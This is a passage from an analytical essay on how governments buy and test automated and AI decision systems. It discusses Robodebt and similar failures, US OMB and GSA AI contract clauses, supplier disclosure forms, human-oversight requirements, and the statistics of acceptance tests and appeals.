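The models in the 2025 studies are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. A better model can also reduce the loss directly. Given the statute and the full file, it could distinguish a child's toy car from the vehicles the council had in mind, even if nobody had listed toy cars. It could also elicit facts from a debtor that no form mentions, such as a relative's illness.

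But someone still has to specify the legal test in the prompt. For bankruptcy cases, that means choosing between the *Brunner* test and the more flexible one, and deciding who loses if the evidence is missing. Defining hardship in the prompt as income below the poverty line would repeat the law students' mistake, however good the model is. A model also cannot use identical wage records to distinguish between the two Mary Does in Michigan. It can only request more evidence, and only if the agency allows it to leave a case undecided.

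Somebody also has to choose the correct answers for the test set. If an agency had taken them from Robodebt's 2017 debts, a model that averaged people's income would have scored well.

Language models make it cheaper to check one encoding of a statute against others. An agency could have several models encode the same statute separately, as Witt and colleagues did with people, and run all the versions on the same cases. Where the results differ, a lawyer should examine the statute. Agreement is weaker evidence that the encodings are correct, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

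### How much officials differ

A specification that loses something may still be better than the decisions it replaces. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88%.

If both judges had seen the same 100 applications, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. If each application has one correct answer, one judge must have been wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate would be at least 41.5%. The judges saw different applicants, whose cases may have differed in strength, but it is hard to believe this explains a gap of 83 points. Similar grant rates would not prove consistency, because two judges could each grant half of the applications and disagree about every one.

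Disability decisions also depend on the official. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that about 23% of applicants for US disability insurance were marginal cases, whose outcome could depend on which examiner they got. The other 77% would have received the same decision from a strict or a lenient examiner, which is more reassuring than the Miami figures.

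Speeding fines make it easier to separate fair reasons for variation from unfair ones, because automatic cameras record who is speeding regardless of race or gender. *Man vs. Machine* compares tickets from police officers in Lafayette, Louisiana, with tickets from cameras. Drivers ticketed by officers were significantly more likely to be African-American or female than those ticketed by cameras.

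Officers also choose how severe a ticket is. In Florida, the fine jumps when a driver is 10 mph over the limit, and officers often record 9 mph over as a break. According to Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017), 35% of white drivers received this break, compared with 25% of Black and Hispanic drivers. The recorded speed is a label that reflects the officer's leniency, so a model trained on these tickets would associate white drivers with less serious speeding.

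A system that used the measured speed would eliminate both the ten-point gap and the break itself. Of 100 white drivers and 100 Black or Hispanic drivers, a total of 60 would lose the break. The state could instead raise the threshold for the higher fine, which would treat everyone equally without making everyone pay more. Both options are policy decisions, but a supplier told only to "record speeds accurately" would choose the measured speed, the harsher option, by default.

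Officers may have had good reason for some of their discretion. In *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?*, Goncalves and Mello (2022) used differences in officers' harshness to estimate the effect of fines. Raising a fine by $100 reduced a driver's chance of another speeding offence in the next year by about 7%. Officers tended to give harsher fines to the drivers most likely to speed again, even though fines deterred those drivers less. This suggests that officers were using information about individual drivers that a flat fine would lose, perhaps to punish persistent offenders more severely.

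Race does not seem to be a useful proxy for repeat speeding. Research published by the Cato Institute (2023) found no racial differences in how often drivers sped again, although race affected their chance of being stopped. The researchers concluded that cameras could reduce selective enforcement.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, accept that automation can reduce bias but want to preserve some human discretion. They propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, such as detecting offences, it should keep people involved at another, such as deciding on punishment. This would let an officer excuse a driver who was rushing someone to hospital. Discretion could also bring back the racial gap in who is let off, unless officers have to record their reasons and somebody compares them.

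An average error rate can hide this choice between fairness to individuals and consistency. Suppose officials set a benefit at the correct amount on average, but their individual decisions typically miss it by £30 in either direction. A program always pays £20 too little. Statisticians often measure error as

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The officials score 0 + 30² = 900 and the program scores 20² + 0 = 400, so the program is more accurate by this measure. But it underpays every claimant, while the officials overpay about half of them. The program's error is much easier to correct, since adding £20 to every payment removes it. That advantage disappears if nobody knows the correct amount, or if the agency treats the program's answer as correct.

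Before writing a specification, an agency could find out why its officials' decisions vary by giving several of them the same files and recording each one's answer and reasons separately. If they disagree because some noticed a fact that the law makes relevant, the specification needs a place for that fact. If they cannot give a lawful reason for the difference, a fixed rule would be an improvement.

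## Contract terms for AI and proposals to keep the legal test

An agency that knows why its officials disagree about certain cases must still decide how a new system should handle those cases, and it often does so while buying the system. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that choices about a system's data, its tolerance for errors and the discretion it removes are policy decisions, although agencies treat them as purchasing details.

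A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons before it makes a binding rule. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts from this process. Purchasing has its own procedures, but they mainly protect competition and price, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the outcome.

Mulligan and Bamberger open with COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used at sentencing to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. According to the state, men and women received the same assessment, but COMPAS compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. If a raw score was higher than 50% of the men's scores and 80% of the women's, a woman with that score would look like a greater risk than a man with the same score. Whether a sentencing court may use gender in this way is a serious constitutional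 question. But when an offender named Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in 2017, the federal government advised against it, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the use of gender, and concluded that the state had left the choice to the vendor.

They want agencies to treat such choices as policymaking, with expert advice, published reasons and public comment. They also propose "contestable design", which shows officials the values built into a system and lets them question those values while using it. For expertise, they looked to central teams of government technologists such as 18F, which the government closed in 2025.

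The argument explains how agencies can avoid public comment through a purchase, but they can also avoid it without buying anything. Australian officials devised Robodebt's averaging rule themselves, and Dutch managers set their debt thresholds internally. Public comment also takes months, so no agency could seek it on every setting. An agency could reserve it for settings that change who qualifies, who has to prove something or whose case a person decides. Local governments may also acquire some AI without an ordinary tender, a problem researchers raise in Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government*.

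### "Fit for purpose"

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its general terms for AI are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), by OMB's director, Vought. The memorandum covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and older contracts once an agency renews them, but not national security systems.

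M-25-22 requires agencies to make sure that an AI system is "fit for purpose". To meet this requirement, the supplier must give the agency access and time to run independent tests, and the contract must describe the supplier's own testing procedures. The agency uses its own test data, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and be hidden from the supplier. If the agency lets the supplier do the testing, it must require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

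These conditions are better than those in the British template for Horizon-sized contracts, where the supplier drafts the test plans and specifies the data. But "purpose" is open to interpretation, and the agency chooses the purpose. Vought warns agencies to check that any metric linked to payment is tied to "desired business and mission outcomes". Robodebt's savings target would have qualified as a business outcome. M-25-22 does not require a record linking a system's rules to the statute, so an agency could follow the memo carefully and still test a system against the wrong law.

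### "Truth-seeking" as a contract term

OMB's second memorandum started from a political standard. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The memorandum requires federal contracts for large language models to include two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It took effect on 11 December 2025 and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

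A supplier must provide at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out proper and improper uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general email inbox.

None of these has to state how often the model gives true answers, although a card often includes benchmark scores. An agency can ask for more, such as the supplier's bias tests or the standing instructions it gives the model. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Vought also wants contracts to make the principles "material" to payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

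Agencies then had to write the clauses. The Department of Energy put one version in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole government, wrote another as part of a clause that mainly protects government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final wording.

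| | M-26-04 | Energy clause | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The model "shall be truthful" and acknowledge uncertainty | The system is "oriented toward" accurate outputs "with documented limitations" | The supplier makes "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy |
| Neutrality | The model does not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas"; developers do not intentionally build in hidden partisan judgements | The system does not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The ban on partisan judgements is gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
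| Remedy | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct a violation | Time to correct it, then withheld payment, suspension or termination | The government can suspend use at any time |

The Department of Energy's clause on truth-seeking omits part of OMB's definition. M-26-04 requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty in its answers when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The clause instead requires the supplier to document the system's limitations and warn users about them. A supplier could meet that requirement with a model that answers every doubtful question with complete confidence, as long as the manual mentions the problem. The department had OMB's full definition, which its letter repeats a few pages before the clause.

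Energy's neutrality term is broader than OMB's. OMB bans partisan judgements that developers build in "intentionally". Energy kept that word for partisan framing, but its main duty covers any systematic tilt, whether or not the developer intended it. Leaving out intent makes a breach easier to prove, just as it made fraud easier to find in Michigan.

A supplier under the Department of Energy's clause has to test for such a tilt, for example with "prompt pairs". A tester asks the model to summarise the records of two senators, one from each party, and compares the answers. But if one senator has passed more laws or been convicted of a crime, two equally flattering summaries would be less truthful. The clause also protects every "viewpoint", including the view that the Earth is flat, which a correct answer would disfavour. The principles conflict in such cases, and somebody has to decide which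 matters more and write that into a scoring guide. As in the labelling experiments, the result may also depend on whether annotators are asked "is this answer more positive?" or "is this answer biased?"

The department only has to accept and pay for deliverables that meet the principles, so the scoring guide can determine whether a supplier is paid. The phrase "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" does not make clear who writes the tests. If the supplier provides them, it can adjust its model to pass, which M-25-22 is meant to prevent.

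### What is in force in late 2026

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but its purchasing officers could use it earlier. GSA issued it as a "class deviation" from its own regulations, so it lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide purchasing scheme in November. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data.

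GSA took two rounds of comments on drafts of its AI clause and received more than 75 in the second. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and that "unbiased AI principles" was one of the disputed terms. That term has mostly disappeared from the clause. M-26-04 still requires contract terms on both principles, so an agency that uses GSA's clause may have to add a neutrality term of its own. Suppliers could comment on the standard wording, which partly answers Mulligan and Bamberger, but people who depend on benefits get no similar chance to comment on the settings of each system an agency buys.

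"Reasonable efforts" is a familiar legal phrase, and a supplier could support its case with records of its training, tests and corrections. A promise of reasonable efforts is therefore easier to price than a promise that a model will be truthful. But a supplier can make reasonable efforts and still deliver a model that often gets the law wrong. Because the government keeps the right to run its own assessments, it can discover such errors and stop using the model even if the supplier has not broken the contract.

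These new terms would not cover most of the failures in the earlier cases, because MiDAS, Horizon and the Robodebt calculation all followed fixed rules. M-26-04 and GSA's clause concern language models. The Department of Energy's definition of AI excludes "simple automation or rule-based systems", although another passage in its letter mentions automation.

The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, are broader. They have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, and public bodies can choose to attach either to a contract. The full version requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the buyer to reasonably understand how it works. To meet this requirement, the supplier provides technical documentation and instructions for use. The supplier must also help the public body explain a particular outcome to the person affected, which would address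 the kind of loss caused by Indiana's coded notices. But the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer still has to turn "sufficiently transparent" into something it can test before paying.

IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from an international engineering body, sets out a process for government buyers, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Its stated aim is to help them "serve the public interest". Suppliers address that aim only indirectly, by answering the buyer's questions about their product and risk management and by providing evidence. The standard's main advantage is that it starts before the tender, when an agency can still decide not to automate a legal test. A buyer without legal and technical staff will struggle to judge suppliers' answers.

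### What suppliers disclose

All of these terms rely on documents that suppliers write about their own products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies how useful such documents are to American state and local governments. It examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, created the form, and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

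The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers separately scored how much each form disclosed, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), and then settled their disagreements.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score on this. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others included a number that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No supplier reported results on a public dataset.

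The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements. Suppliers also feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain their methods. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Agencies also had mixed aims. One official wanted to know about training data because of the risks to women and people of colour, while another did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

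Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation and judging quality by audits, pilots and system tests. Their scores measure disclosure, so a supplier with a poor form may still have a good product. The forms were voluntary and often public. A federal agency that makes similar documents a condition of payment, and keeps them confidential, may get fuller answers. But a contract cannot make a supplier disclose what it doesn't know, and even a complete model card would not show whether a system asks about intent.

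### Requirements for human oversight

Tenders often include a promise of human oversight without specifying what the person overseeing the system must be able to do. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy to fill this gap. They derived its five groups of requirements by combining earlier research on human-AI interaction, AI ethics, software requirements and public purchasing.

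| Group | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Which decisions the system must explain, to whom and when |
| Human control | Where a person must confirm a decision, and how to override one |
| User competence | Training, and limits on mental workload when time is short |
| Accountability | Records of inputs, outputs, model versions and who acted |
| Predictability | Approval of model updates, and notice to users when behaviour changes |

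A buyer can make each of these a mandatory requirement, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition of acceptance. For example, a contract for a case-handling system might require that an official can override every recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. Representative users would then test both features on realistic cases before the buyer accepts the system.

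The taxonomy is conceptual, and Abbasi and colleagues leave testing it to future work. Applying it would have exposed some of the earlier problems. The Dutch settlement programme did not record which letters an employee had approved, which would have been a defect under the accountability requirements. But they use "traceability" to mean a record of what the system and its users did, which does not include a link from each rule to the law. A system could therefore meet all five groups of requirements while averaging people's annual income.

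### Linking rules to the law and updating them

A legal traceability register, which links each rule to the law, could fill that gap. It should also list at least one test for each provision. The register reveals provisions that have no rule and rules that have no legal source, such as Michigan's inference of intent from silence.

The work required depends on the size of the system. Deloitte identified the lack of such a register as the main cause of DEWR's compliance problems. DEWR had 368 business rules. If linking each one took three hours of staff time, the first version would take about 1,100 hours, or around eight months of one person's work. Keeping the register current would take further work, but far less than reverse-engineering the code whenever somebody questions a decision.

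As the Dutch and Robodebt cases showed, a register can't correct a court's misreading of the law or stop officials who ignore legal advice. It is most useful against honest omissions, especially if a lawyer who did not write the rules fills in the legal column.

A contract could also require a supplier to update the system within a set number of days after a change in the law, but somebody has to notice that the change affects the system. DEWR believed that an amendment changing "must" to "may" required no changes to its system. A better trigger would flag every rule linked to an amended section, whether or not anyone thought the amendment mattered. A named lawyer would then have to approve or suspend each flagged rule. Court rulings should trigger the same check because they can change the law's effect without changing its text, as a Dutch Council of State ruling did in 2019.

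Current American contract terms address changes to the model. Will describes a GSA clause that requires a supplier to report within seven days any material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. The Department of Energy requires notice before a material change. The timing matters in a large system. Robodebt, for example, sent about 20,000 letters in seven days. Neither term requires notice when the law changes and the model stays the same.

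### "Refer to a person" as a correct answer

A contract can make "refer to a person" a valid output for cases that the record cannot settle, such as those of the two Mary Does in Michigan.

An agency can work out when a referral is worthwhile. If a review costs c, a wrong decision does harm h and the reviewer would correct the mistake, the system should refer a case when the probability of a mistake is greater than

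c / h

If a review costs £40 and a wrong refusal does £2,000 of harm, the system should refer for review any refusal with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. Referring 10% of 100,000 cases a year would cost £400,000. Michigan required full automation, which nominally reduced this cost to zero.

The acceptance test has to reward appropriate referrals. If it counts every referral as a failure, a supplier will set the system to guess. If it counts only wrong answers, a system that refers every case will get a perfect score. The buyer therefore needs to measure the error rate among the cases the system decides, the share of cases it refers, and whether it refers the test cases that a lawyer has marked as undecidable from the record.

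Officials may also approve referred cases without really reviewing them. If five officials each work 40 hours a week and together receive 3,000 referrals a week, they have four minutes for each case. Abbasi and colleagues warn of controls that are "technically present but practically unusable", and a manager's demand for high output can have the same effect as a badly designed screen. A low rate of disagreement with the system doesn't prove that officials are failing to review cases, because the system could usually be right.

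An agency can test the review directly by inserting old files in which the recommendation is known to be wrong. If officials catch only 20 of 100 such mistakes, the review provides little protection. The agency would have to pay for the time spent on these files and keep the test decisions from reaching real claimants. It would also need enough staff to act on a bad result, since telling the same five officials to be more careful would not give them more than four minutes per file.

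### What 300 correct answers show

Even if a system gets all 300 cases in an acceptance test right, the result is not enough for the buyer to conclude that the system almost never makes mistakes.

If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that the test leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

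The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 cases, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would still pass this test about 5% of the time, so the buyer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. In a programme that makes a million decisions a year, that could still mean almost 10,000 wrong ones.

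| Correct answers, with no errors | Error rate is below about | Possible errors in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Three hundred versions of the same payslip are closer to one case than to 300. The calculation also assumes that the expected answers are legally correct and that nobody changes the system after the test.

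The limit applies only to the cases as a whole. If just six of the 300 involve domestic violence and all six answers are correct, the agency can be 95% confident only that the error rate for such cases is below about 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). To bring that figure below 1%, it would need 300 domestic violence cases. If a lawyer needed an hour to decide the correct answer for each, this one group would take 300 hours.

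A supplier that sees which cases its system got wrong can also correct only those and leave similar mistakes elsewhere. Keeping the cases secret, as M-25-22 requires for independent tests, prevents this the first time, but repeated attempts weaken the protection even if the cases are new each time. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 300 cases without a mistake, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The buyer should limit the number of attempts, use new cases for each and count failed tests as evidence. Each new set of cases takes about another 300 hours of legal work.

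### Learning from appeals

Appeals are a good source of difficult test cases because a judge or tribunal has already decided the correct answer, with legal authority that a paid annotator lacks. If Human Services had turned the tribunal's Robodebt decisions into tests, its software would have failed them. The agency would need to remove personal details and reconstruct the record as it stood at the original decision, since people often bring new evidence to an appeal.

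As with WISeR, appeals do not reveal the overall error rate. They can also repeat a court's mistake, as the Dutch appeals of 2016 would have done. An agency should therefore combine appeals with a random sample of ordinary decisions and review both after important rulings.

Buyers could also make the share of decisions overturned on appeal a service level. This would bring the legal outcome into a contract that might otherwise measure only speed and availability. But that share equals the share of decisions appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeed. If 8% of people appeal and half of them win, the figure is 4%. If a longer form deterred half of the appeals, the figure would fall to 2% with the same success rate, even though the decisions were just as bad. A supplier that writes the letters or runs the helpline could therefore profit from making appeals harder.

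Basing payment on a random sample of decisions would avoid that incentive, although having independent reviewers check the sample would cost money. Overturned decisions are more useful as a warning. When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency should search for everyone else affected and record how long it takes to correct their cases. Centrelink instead kept averaging people's income after losing tribunal cases.

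### Publishing the rules

When an agency publishes its rules, people outside it can compare them with the law, which Whiteford could not do with Robodebt in 2017. For a language model, the published material would include the instructions it receives about the legal test and the questions that annotators answered.

Suppliers object that publication would give their work to competitors. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that its methods were "our edge". This is a reasonable argument for keeping a model's weights or a fraud-detection method secret, and publishing a fraud-detection method could also help people commit fraud. The argument is much weaker for rules that decide who qualifies for a benefit, because those rules are supposed to restate public law. An agency could publish the eligibility rules and show the fraud-detection rules to independent experts, as the Robodebt inquiry recommended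 for automated systems. It should settle the publication terms before signing the contract, because buying the right to publish later may cost much more.

### Who pays when the law is unclear

Suppliers' stronger objection to an open-ended duty to comply with the law is that they do not know how courts will interpret a statute or what Parliament will change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a ruling will force a £10 million rebuild. The expected cost is £500,000, but a small company could not survive the full bill, so it would either charge far more than £500,000 or not bid. That might leave only large suppliers, and the agency would pay them for the risk even if the ruling never came.

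Buyers have dealt with this in different ways. Indiana's clause 1.4(5) used the Policy Objectives to interpret vague terms but barred them from expanding IBM's duties. GSA capped a supplier's liability for the cost of shutting down a system at 25% of the order after a termination for the supplier's own failures. On a $10 million order, the cap is $2.5 million. A cap makes the risk easier to price, but the public has to pay for any loss above it.

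An agency could instead divide the work, deciding what the law means itself and keeping the risk that a court disagrees. The supplier would promise to carry out that interpretation accurately and make later changes at an agreed hourly rate, with a reserve of hours included in the original price. The supplier would also have to report in writing any rule for which it could not find a legal source. In Michigan, this would probably have taken FAST only a few hours. To keep officials from ignoring the warning, the contract could require a written answer from a lawyer outside the project before the agency accepts the work.
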